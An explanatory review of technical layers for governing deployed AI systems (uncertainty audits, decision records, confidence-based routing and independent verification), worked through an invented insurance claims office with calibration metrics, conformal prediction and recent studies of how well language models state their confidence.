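# Auditing uncertainty, recording decisions and routing by confidence in deployed AI systems

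## The four layers and the problem they answer

An AI system is deployed when an organisation uses it on real cases where the output has consequences, such as scoring bank transactions for fraud, reading scans, answering a helpline or deciding insurance claims. The model is only one part of the system. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies on who is accountable for the errors of large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and reply in prose. It identifies four groups of people around the model. Providers supply it and decide when to release it. Integrators build the prompts, document search and software tools around it. Deployers set policy and fit the system into a workflow, and overseers supervise it. A provider can update the model and a deployer can change the documents it searches, so the system may change within a week of a regulator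 inspecting it.

Deployed AI systems make mistakes, including some that nobody saw in testing. Researchers and engineers have proposed four technical layers to control these mistakes: auditing the system's stated uncertainty, recording each decision so that someone can reconstruct it, routing doubtful cases to a stronger model or a person, and having an independent party verify outputs and claims. The hope is that people can govern a fallible system if they can tell where it is likely to go wrong, limit what it does there, and find out afterwards what happened.

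### What an average leaves out

Developers usually report a system's performance as an average. A model that is right on 94 of 100 test cases has an accuracy of 94%, but that figure doesn't identify the six errors, and the model answers all hundred cases in the same format. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, treats this as a basic drawback of ordinary machine learning: the model always returns a prediction, even when it is likely to be wrong. The prose that language models produce makes this harder to notice. How sure an answer sounds is not a reliable sign of whether anything supports it, although assistants do hedge and decline, as Chaturvedi and colleagues concede.

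Average accuracy is also weak evidence for the decision to use a system at all. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that run the same diagnostic model, each with 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomised rollout, so it can compare results with the old standard of care. It also logs the cases where clinicians overrule the model, watches for drift in the model's confidence and keeps an audit trail. Hospital B let clinicians use the model wherever they found it helpful, and has only the accuracy figure. B's patients may be no worse off than A's, but only A can defend its decision to use the model, and B would have trouble noticing if results got worse.

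### Following the rules and still not knowing

An organisation can follow all its rules and still be unable to explain a bad decision. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) attributes this to confusing compliance evidence, which shows that staff followed a process, with governance evidence, which lets someone judge afterwards whether the process was good enough for the risk.

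His example is a fraud check. A model gives a transaction a risk score of 0.72. The bank's rule sends anything scoring 0.75 or higher to a reviewer, so the transaction passes. It later turns out to be fraudulent, although everyone followed the rule. An investigator has to ask whether the model scored the transaction correctly, whether 0.75 was a sensible cut-off for that type of transaction, and whether information was lost between the score and the rule. Replaying the decision from a good enough log will only produce 0.72 again, but the investigator needs to know whether the model had the right data and was fit for the job.

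The parts of a decision record often exist but are stored in different places. Model software logs the model's run, rule engines log which rules fired, and infrastructure tools log the health of the servers. Regulators and standards bodies prescribe what firms should keep, but not in what format. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this the Fragmented Trace Problem and proposes a single format for the whole record, the Decision Event Schema.

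*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an experiment set in a small licensed firm with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as searching a database and sending emails. In every run without added controls, the agent's queries left no record. The agent had assembled and then discarded 219 ineligible contacts, and the only evidence was a transcript that nobody kept. If a regulator had asked what the agent did last quarter, the firm could have provided only the sent emails.

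Keeping a complete trace would not fully solve this either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that the user may still be unable to understand it, a harmed third party may be unable to see it, or it may be useless because it never reaches anyone who can order a remedy.

### The four layers

An uncertainty audit tests whether a system's stated confidence is accurate, and whoever runs it must be free to report the result. The system gives each output a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is its stated probability that the output is correct. Much of the audit concerns calibration, which means that the scores match how often the outputs are correct. For example, nine in ten outputs scored 0.9 should be correct.

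A decision record is what the organisation stores when it makes a decision: the inputs, versions, score, threshold, route, outcome and any human override. Traceability means that someone can later reconstruct the decision from that record. Recording a decision does not change it. In the experiment with the licensed firm, the record-keeping component had no effect on any outcome measure, but *Intent Drift at SME Scale* identifies it as the part such a firm would probably value most.

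Routing uses a recorded rule to send a case to one of several handlers (the system itself, a stronger model, or a person). The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. If the system's confidence is below the threshold, the case goes to another handler, which is called deferral.

Independent verification is a check whose errors, evidence and interests are separate from those of the system or provider being checked. It can concern a single output, such as an insurer's decision to refuse a claim, or a general statement by the provider, such as how accurate its model is. General statements are harder to verify once a model is in use, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved how to verify audit results at the moment of use, so that a customer could confirm that the model answering them has the properties its developer claims.

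People easily confuse uncertainty audits with independent verification, since an outsider may carry out both. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a design for supervising AI systems from outside, helps separate them by distinguishing a model's doubt about a case from the doubt that arises when checkers have examined very few cases of that kind. A model can be extremely confident about a type of case that nobody has audited. In this design, either kind of doubt is reason enough to defer.

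Three familiar practices overlap with the layers but serve a different purpose. The first is evaluation before release, which tests one version of a system on chosen cases. The layers operate during use, when the cases are live and the version may have changed. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance with over 300 references, names evaluation that poorly reflects the risks of real deployment as one of the field's three main problems.

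Explainability methods try to explain why a model produced an output, for instance by ranking the inputs that influenced it most. A decision record may show that a loan application listed a certain income and that the model refused it with confidence 0.90, but it isn't meant to explain the refusal.

Content filters block forbidden inputs or outputs, such as toxic text or prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Jiang and colleagues discuss them as defences against attack. A filter would not block a polite, well-written message that mistakenly refuses a valid insurance claim, because the message contains no forbidden content.

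### The argument in five premises

The case for the layers rests on five premises:

1. Some errors survive testing.
2. The system carries a signal that separates doubtful cases from safe ones.
3. People can check that signal.
4. A record lets people find errors and correct them.
5. A second check fails on different cases from the first.

If all five hold, an organisation can use a system that makes some errors. It can leave the safe cases to the system, withhold the doubtful ones, catch some of the remaining errors with a second check, and trace and repair those that still get through.

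Bank supervisors take premise 1 for granted. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that material risk can remain even after sound modelling and rigorous validation. Hendrickx and colleagues explain how this happens. Two outcomes may overlap in the data because the fact that would distinguish them is missing. The type of model may be unable to fit the true pattern, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Or a new case may resemble nothing in the training data, perhaps because a sensor broke or the world changed. Collecting more data of the same sort does not fix the first two problems. For language models, Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a formal result that a model calibrated to its training data must invent facts at some minimum rate, which depends on the share of facts that appear in the data only once.

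Routing by confidence does better than random review only because of premise 2. If an office sent a random tenth of its cases to careful human reviewers, they would remove about a tenth of the errors. Sending the tenth with the lowest confidence scores would remove more only if wrong answers are concentrated among those cases.

Premise 3 is included because the fallible system also produces the score, so an unchecked score may be as wrong as the answer it comes with. Checking the score requires labels, the true answers that someone can compare with each output to mark it right or wrong.

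Premise 4 covers both finding errors and correcting them. People who build logging systems tend to concentrate on finding errors, but correcting them takes a person with the authority to reopen the decision. As for premise 5, if the second check misses exactly the cases that the first one missed, the organisation has paid for a check that catches no additional errors.

Any of the five could be false of a particular system. Later sections test each of them.

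### Where the proposals come from

The earliest source of these methods is the reject option in pattern recognition, a rule that lets a classifier decline to classify. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow, while Hendrickx and colleagues point to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. Chow's rule chooses the most probable class, but refuses to classify if that class's probability is below 1 − λ. Here λ is the penalty for a refusal, on a scale where an error has a penalty of 1 and a correct answer has none. If the penalty for a refusal is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Routing by confidence is still recognisably this rule, except that refused cases now go to somebody.

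Banks developed a second tradition, model risk management, for the statistical models they use in lending and trading. The guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued on April 17, 2026 replaces a 2011 letter. One of its central ideas is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who know enough to criticise the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards. Its scope excludes generative and agentic AI, which many of the newer proposals are about, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-moving. The regulators still expect banks to work out suitable controls for such tools themselves.

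A third source is redundant software. Engineers of safety-critical systems have had separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and have then run the versions side by side to compare the results. Srivastava and Sah say their own framework also draws on financial audits and assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

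The frameworks of 2025 and 2026 recombine these parts. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) requires high-risk actions to pass a human review gate and the riskiest to have more than one approver. The system logs each human decision with a timestamp and the operator's credentials. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) grades problems in a deployed system by escalation states such as Monitored, Restricted and Critical. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) provides for humans to authorise risky or low-confidence actions, and allows the organisation to loosen oversight as the agent proves reliable.

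*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) states the routing rule in symbols. A case can be automated only if, among other conditions, confidence reaches a minimum, risk stays under a limit, and there is sufficient authority for the decision. If authority is insufficient, the case is escalated however high the confidence.

Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a small language model to answer YES, NO or TBD, where TBD means the evidence is insufficient and the case should go elsewhere. The thresholds sit outside the model, so an operator can change them without retraining it, as long as the change is recorded. The design also calls for a record of each prediction with the model version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final route. On 44,597 test cases the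 model was right 82.6% of the time. It did worst on TBD, which is a weakness in a design built around deferral. Its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) was 0.80 for TBD, 0.83 for YES and 0.85 for NO. The test used held-out data, not live decisions, and Chandrasekaran says every new domain would need its own calibration and validation.

Even that much testing is unusual. Many of the recent proposals are preprints by one or a few authors, based on analysis with little or no deployment experience. Chaturvedi and colleagues likewise found that, across their 122 studies, researchers had argued for most mechanisms without measuring them. They acknowledge that their own layered design is a synthesis that nobody has validated. The frameworks draw on the same earlier work and start from similar premises, so one would expect their agreement with each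 other whether or not the layers work.

### A claims office

The example from here on is an invented claims office that receives 10,000 insurance claims a month. A model marks each claim "pay" or "refuse" and outputs a confidence level, which for simplicity takes only three values.

| Stated confidence | Claims per month | Share the model gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 6,000 | 97% |
| 0.90 | 3,000 | 82% |
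| 0.65 | 1,000 | 60% |

The staff can see the first two columns as the claims come in. The third requires the true answer for each claim, which a real office would learn late or, for some claims, never. A customer whose valid claim the office refused may well complain, but one who received money by mistake has little reason to contact the office.

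## What a confidence score claims

The claims office's model assigns a score of 0.90 to 3,000 claims a month and gets 82% of them right. That makes 0.90 too high as a probability, but the score could still be useful for picking out the claims that need a second look. A score can be accurate as a probability or useful for choosing claims to review without being both.

### Calibration and discrimination

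Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a system perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

Pr(output is correct | confidence = p) = p

The vertical bar means "given that". The definition applies to the whole group of outputs that share a score, so no single output can satisfy or violate it. The office's model violates it in every band, by one percentage point at 0.98, eight at 0.90 and five at 0.65.

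Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores. The usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every correct output scores higher than every incorrect one, and 0.5 means the score does no better than random ordering. The claims office's scores have an AUROC of 0.78. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but would not change the AUROC.

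### Measuring the claims office

The simplest measure of miscalibration is the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy. For the office it is 0.923 − 0.888 = 0.035, and the positive sign means overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap alongside a second measure because each misses something. The signed gap, for example, can be zero when a model is overconfident on half its cases and underconfident on the other half.

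Their second measure, expected calibration error (ECE), avoids that by grouping outputs into bins by score and ignoring the sign of each bin's gap:

ECE = Σ wₖ |aₖ − cₖ|

Here wₖ is the share of outputs in bin k, aₖ is that bin's accuracy and cₖ is its mean confidence. With one bin per band, the office gets 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.035. This equals the signed gap only because all three bands err in the same direction.

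The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. A correct claim at 0.90 adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. When a system uses only a few distinct scores, the total splits exactly into two parts, as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out:

Brier score = Σ wₖ (pₖ − aₖ)² + Σ wₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ)

The left-hand sum measures miscalibration. The right-hand sum, often called refinement loss, is small when the predictions in each band are nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect.

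| Stated confidence | Share of claims | Share right | Miscalibration | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.0001 | 0.0175 |
| 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.0019 | 0.0443 |
| 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.0003 | 0.0240 |
| All claims | 1.0 | 0.888 | 0.0022 | 0.0857 |

The Brier score is therefore about 0.088, of which only about 0.002 is miscalibration.

A model that gave the same answers but attached 0.888 to every claim would have a signed gap and a calibration error of zero, a Brier score of 0.888 × 0.112, or about 0.099, and an AUROC of 0.5. It would be useless for routing, since any threshold would send either every claim to a reviewer or none. With the original scores, the 1,000 claims in the lowest band contain 400 of the month's 1,120 errors, while a random 1,000 would contain about 112. The office should therefore prefer the original model, even though it is worse calibrated.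 Premise 2 of the argument for the layers, that some signal separates doubtful cases from safe ones, concerns discrimination, and a low calibration error is no evidence for it.

### Proper scoring rules

The constant model also shows that anyone judged on calibration error alone can do well by reporting the average. A proper scoring rule removes that temptation: nobody can improve their expected score by stating something other than their true belief. The Brier score is one. Suppose a forecaster believes an output is correct with probability q and states p. The expected penalty is

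q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is p = q. For a claim with an 82% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.148 for stating 0.82, 0.154 for stating 0.90 and 0.18 for stating 1.

Without the square, the score would reward overstating confidence. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and the outcome, stating 0.82 would give an average penalty of 0.295, while stating 1 would give 0.18. Logarithmic loss, which is −log of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score for a finite list of outcomes splits into a calibration part and a part for how well the forecasts separate cases, so the kind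 of split in the office's table isn't specific to squared penalties.

A Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score does not establish good calibration, although people sometimes read it that way. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models, treats lower Brier scores as better calibration. Its baseline is 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at four-choice questions and states 25% confidence each time. That guesser is perfectly calibrated, yet a model that answered every question correctly while stating 90% confidence would get a much better score, 0.01, despite being underconfident by ten percentage points. Much of the difference between models on such a ranking comes from how many questions they got right.

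### The trouble with bins

Each of the office's three scores is its own bin, but most models produce a continuous range of scores, so somebody has to choose the bin boundaries.

If the bins are too wide, errors cancel inside them. Suppose 500 outputs are scored 0.82 and 92% of them are right, while another 500 are scored 0.88 and 78% are right. Every score is off by ten points, but in a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured error is zero. The same effect appears in 123 rain forecasts from a 1920 paper, reprinted in *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021). If each forecast is counted at the middle of its ten-point range, the calibration error is about 0.049 with ten bins and 0.032 with two, because forecasts that were too high offset forecasts that were too low in the lower of the two bins.

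Narrow bins, by contrast, can overstate calibration error because each holds few outputs. If a perfectly calibrated model scores ten outputs at 0.9, exactly nine will be right only 39% of the time. Any other count registers as error, and overshoots and undershoots don't cancel because the metric uses absolute values. Binned calibration error therefore tends to be positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, as *V-ECE* (2026) notes. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) reports that bins holding equal numbers of outputs give less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

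More labels help, but they can't guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate an impossibility result for the squared version of calibration error. If a model's scores can take every value around some point c, then for any estimator and any sample size, there is a distribution of cases on which the estimator is off by at least c(1 − c)/2 on average, which is 0.125 at c = 0.5.

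Their own measure, rankECE, sorts outputs by score and multiplies each output's error (outcome minus score) by its neighbour's. If the model is calibrated, these products average zero. The measure cannot systematically overstate the squared calibration error, and it is close to that error unless miscalibration varies sharply between neighbouring scores.

A small change in a model's scores can change its calibration error sharply, even when that error is known exactly. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a proof that a model can be arbitrarily close to a calibrated one and still have an error near one half. For example, if a model gives 0.501 to every correct output and 0.499 to every wrong one, with equal numbers of each, its error is 0.499, although the scores separate right from wrong perfectly. Rounding every score to 0.5 reduces the error to zero, but the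 scores then no longer separate right from wrong.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for miscalibration has one adjustable number. Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a raw number z, called a logit, for each possible answer. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same constant T before converting them:

probability of answer k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them further apart. An engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on labelled cases that the model did not train on. Accuracy doesn't change, because the most probable answer remains the same.

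The best temperature for the claims office is about 1.23. It turns 0.98 into 0.96, 0.90 into 0.86 and 0.65 into 0.62, and cuts the calibration error from 0.035 to about 0.020. A single temperature can't do better because the middle band needs a large correction and the top band needs a tiny one. With so few distinct scores, the office could instead replace each score with the accuracy observed at that score.

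Either repair leaves the AUROC at 0.78 but changes which cases pass a fixed threshold. At the 0.90 threshold from the example of Chow's rule, the whole middle band, including its 540 errors, passes before the repair, but the office defers all of it afterwards.

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence using a single number, beat more elaborate methods on most of their image tasks. For one image classifier with 100 categories, it cut calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. They assumed that the labelled cases used to fit the number came from the same distribution as later cases. The method also needs the model's logits, which providers of commercial language models often withhold.

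### Lack of knowledge and chance

Recalibration can remove at most the 0.002 of miscalibration in the office's Brier score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) divides the remainder into two parts. The first comes from information in the case file that was lost when the model reduced the file to one number, and lowering it requires a different confidence score. The second would remain even if someone used everything in the file, and only richer or better data would reduce it.

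Researchers usually distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin. No amount of extra training data would let a model predict its flips with better than 50% accuracy.

A confidence score alone doesn't show whether more investigation would help. Suppose two water-damage claims both score 0.65. In one, the plumber's report is missing, and the office should ask for it. In the other, the builders have thrown away the pipe, so nobody can establish whether it burst or slowly corroded. Investigating further would cost money and settle nothing, and sending the claim to a reviewer who sees the same file would mostly add delay. The office has to accept some risk of error and decide who bears it, perhaps by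 paying small claims of that kind.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can shift. The outcome of a coin toss becomes predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the two labels have a clear meaning only within a chosen model of the problem. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show in *Position* that published definitions also contradict each other. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, one on which the answer is certainly yes and one on which it is certainly no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the surviving hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means how many hypotheses survive.

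Software that reports reducible and irreducible uncertainty as separate numbers may not be separating them much. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They also point out that a chatbot can ask a follow-up question to resolve an ambiguity that looked irreducible. For an office, it is probably more useful to ask whether some obtainable document would change the decision, and what it would take to get it.

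### Where the definition strains

A score can be calibrated overall yet wrong for every type of claim. Suppose the office relabels its middle band 0.82, which is the band's average accuracy, and the band contains 2,000 car claims, with 91% right, and 1,000 water damage claims, with 64% right. The calibration error is zero, yet customers with water damage face twice the error rate that the score implies. Using one score for both types adds about 0.005 to the Brier score, more than twice the miscalibration the office started with. The difference shows up only if someone thinks to split the claims by type.

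Confidence scores can also mislead when a question has several right answers. A model asked for one document that would support a burst-pipe claim might put 0.40 on a plumber's invoice, 0.35 on photographs and 0.25 on a repair quote. All three are acceptable, so reporting 0.40 as the system's confidence would make a correct answer look doubtful. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes the general case, in which a model has the knowledge but still spreads its probability over several valid responses. The score has to mean "this answer is acceptable", and whoever marks the answers needs a rule for what counts as acceptable.

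Some confidence scores are about events that happen once. Silva Filho and colleagues quote an old UK Met Office explanation that if a day with an 80% chance of rain stays dry, the forecast wasn't wrong, and only a long run of such days can test it. The explanation doesn't specify which days count as similar. Michael and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about lifespan. They give a model only a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within, say, five years. Each person dies once, but US life tables give the true share of such people who would die within that range. The method works because the question fixes the comparison group. If the question added that the person smokes, the correct probability would change. For the same reason, a customer disputing a refusal at 0.90 learns from the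 score how a group of claims turned out, and still needs someone to look at the facts of their own claim.

### Conformal prediction

Another approach produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, rather than a trustworthy probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain the standard method in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a second model at the office sorts damage into storm, flood or burst pipe, and the office wants sets that contain the true cause at least 80% of the time.

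1. Take nine past claims with known causes that the model did not train on. Note the probability it gave to the true cause of each, for example 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.
2. Subtract each from 1, so that a large number means a bad miss. The results run from 0.05 to 0.90.
3. Find the cut-off. With n past claims and a permitted miss rate α, it is the (n + 1)(1 − α)-th smallest number, rounding the position up. Here that is 10 × 0.8, so the eighth smallest, which is 0.70.
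4. For a new claim, keep every cause whose probability is at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

A claim scored 0.55 for storm, 0.35 for flood and 0.10 for burst pipe gets the set {storm, flood}. A claim scored 0.92 for burst pipe gets the set {burst pipe}.

The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the nine old claims and the new one is equally likely. The new claim's miss is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, and in eight of them it falls at or below the cut-off. This argument doesn't depend on the model being good. If its probabilities were noise, the sets would still reach 80% coverage, but they would be too large to be useful. The argument fails if the mix of claims changes after the office collects its nine.

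The 80% is also an average over possible draws of those nine claims. About 7% of draws leave the true hit rate below 60%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using around 1,000 labelled cases, which typically keeps the rate between 88% and 92% for a 90% target.

This guarantee does not extend to any particular case or group. In the paper's example, group A makes up 90% of people and its sets always contain the answer, while group B makes up 10% and its sets never do, so the overall hit rate is still the promised 90%. The office can run the procedure separately for each group it cares about if it has enough labels for each, but no method can guarantee the rate for every individual case without further assumptions.

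Groups formed by the size of the set matter most for routing. Suppose an office wants the set to contain the right answer for 90% of claims, lets the system decide whenever the set holds one answer, and passes on the rest. If 30% of claims get a set with both "pay" and "refuse", those sets always contain the right answer, so the office reaches 90% if the single-answer sets are right for another 60% of all claims. The system would then be right on 60 of every 70 claims it decides, or 86%. Conformal risk control, an extension that bounds other kinds of error, is one way to target errors in those decisions.

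## How well language models and agents know when they are wrong

The claims office's model scores every claim, but a language model only writes text, so anyone who wants a confidence score has to choose how to get one. The five main methods can give quite different scores for the same answer.

### Getting a score

Token probabilities provide a confidence score with the least extra computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single token such as "refuse", that token's probability can serve as the score. For longer answers, engineers usually take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, because multiplying them would penalise long answers. Tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 multiply to 0.36 but have a geometric mean of 0.71.

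Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, so "The pipe burst" and "a burst pipe" split the probability even though they mean the same thing. Reasoning before answering causes another problem, which Michael and colleagues encountered when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it is almost certain to write C next, even if the reasoning was poor.

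Asking for confidence as a number works with any model and takes a few extra words. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 100, and explain in the prompt that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. The number is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. A hybrid method called P(True) involves asking the model whether its own answer is true and using the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score.

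Another option is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy is a measure of disagreement that first groups the answers by meaning, so that different wordings count as the same answer. In its simplest form it is

H = −Σ pₘ log pₘ

where pₘ is the share of answers with meaning m. If ten answers about a damaged ceiling split eight to two between a burst pipe and a storm, H is 0.50, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 0.69 for an even split. Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time has an entropy of 0.

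A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, average the activations of the last layer and feed them to a two-layer network, leaving the language model unchanged.

Finally, a developer can train the model to state better numbers, using a proper scoring rule as the reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a method called RLCR, whose reward is

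R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)², which is highest when c = p. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model can't do well by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

| Method | What the user needs | Extra cost per answer |
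|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | Almost none |
| Stated number | Text output only | A few words |
| Repeated samples | Text output only | Several full answers, plus comparing them |
| Probe | Activations, and labelled answers for training the probe | Very little |
| Training with a scoring rule | Model weights, labelled questions and a training run | A few words |

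Which method works best seems to depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, calibration error was lowest with token probabilities, at 0.06, compared with 0.20 for repeated samples and 0.22 for stated confidence. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on web research tasks. Stated confidence at the end of a task separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Semantic entropy, which required eight runs of each task, did better than stated confidence only on a set of expert-level exam questions. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the first measured calibration and the second measured discrimination.

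### Confidence Bench

Most offices use commercial models through an interface that returns only text, so the confidence a model states is the score they are most likely to have. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested stated confidence in July 2026 on 15 commercial models. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times, and the researchers kept the questions private to keep them out of training data. The test had 50 questions of each of four kinds: physical puzzles, exact arithmetic, recalling a word from a well-known book, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

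Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Five of the models did worse than the 0.1875 baseline for random guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 0.367. It got 55% of the questions right, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%, with little relation to whether its answers were correct. The one human tester, a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, but one person's score is not enough to establish how people in general would do.

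Accuracy accounts for part of the order, as it does in any ranking by Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83% of the questions right and Opus 4.6 got 76%. On calibration error alone, the human comes first with 0.053, GPT-5 on its standard setting leads the models with 0.067, and Gemini 3.1 Pro drops to sixth among the models with 0.086. Those gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so the order near the top isn't very reliable under either measure. The newest models in the test date from early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

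### Hard questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered a study of when models are overconfident, fixing their analysis before they collected the data. Across 11 models, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Models were overconfident on logic problems and on judging whether a given answer was invented, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

The lifespan test, LifeEval, shows the pattern most clearly because the researchers could change the difficulty without changing anything else. When a guess at someone's age at death had to fall within one year of the truth, models stated 34% confidence on average, and the true probability was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 81%, and the true probability was 92%. People show the same "hard-easy effect", in which confidence falls as questions get harder, but not as fast as accuracy.

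This error would be a problem for the claims office because the difficult claims, which it most needs to send to a reviewer, would have the most inflated scores.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the chat models. The two groups guessed about equally well (54.2% and 52.8%, out of a best possible 56.8%), so the difference was in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, stated almost the same confidence however hard the question was.

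LifeEval may overstate how well the reasoning models know when they are wrong, though. The life tables behind it may have been in their training data. The difficulty is also obvious from the question, since one year is a narrower target than twenty, whereas the difficulty of an insurance claim is not obvious in this way. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

### Training reasoning models to doubt

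Newer results for reasoning models are less encouraging, although the models tested were small. In a September 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from each of three open models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers also came with high confidence. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, had an average calibration error of 0.34 across eight mathematics benchmarks and 0.47 across eight general reasoning benchmarks.

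Training with the RLCR reward on mathematics problems reduced these errors to 0.14 and 0.31. Wang and colleagues think the improvement stops there because the model can learn only from numbers it states during training. A model that nearly always states 95% will rarely state 40%, so it will rarely be rewarded for doing so. They prove that the push towards or away from any number is proportional to how often the model states it.

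Their remedy is to teach the model a wider range of numbers first:

1. Sample 50 answers to each training question and work out the share that are correct.
2. Give each answer a target confidence halfway between that share and its own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are correct, the share is 0.4, so correct answers get 0.7 and wrong ones get 0.2. The average target is still 0.4.
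3. Select equal numbers of answers for each target value, so that high confidence doesn't dominate.
4. Train the model to state the targets for all these answers, but to imitate the reasoning only of the correct ones.

After this preparation, RLCR gave calibration errors of 0.09 on mathematics and 0.18 on general reasoning. AUROC, which measures discrimination, rose from 0.72 for the untrained model to 0.86 on mathematics, but only from 0.66 to 0.71 on general reasoning. An office that bought a model trained this way would still have to test it on claims.

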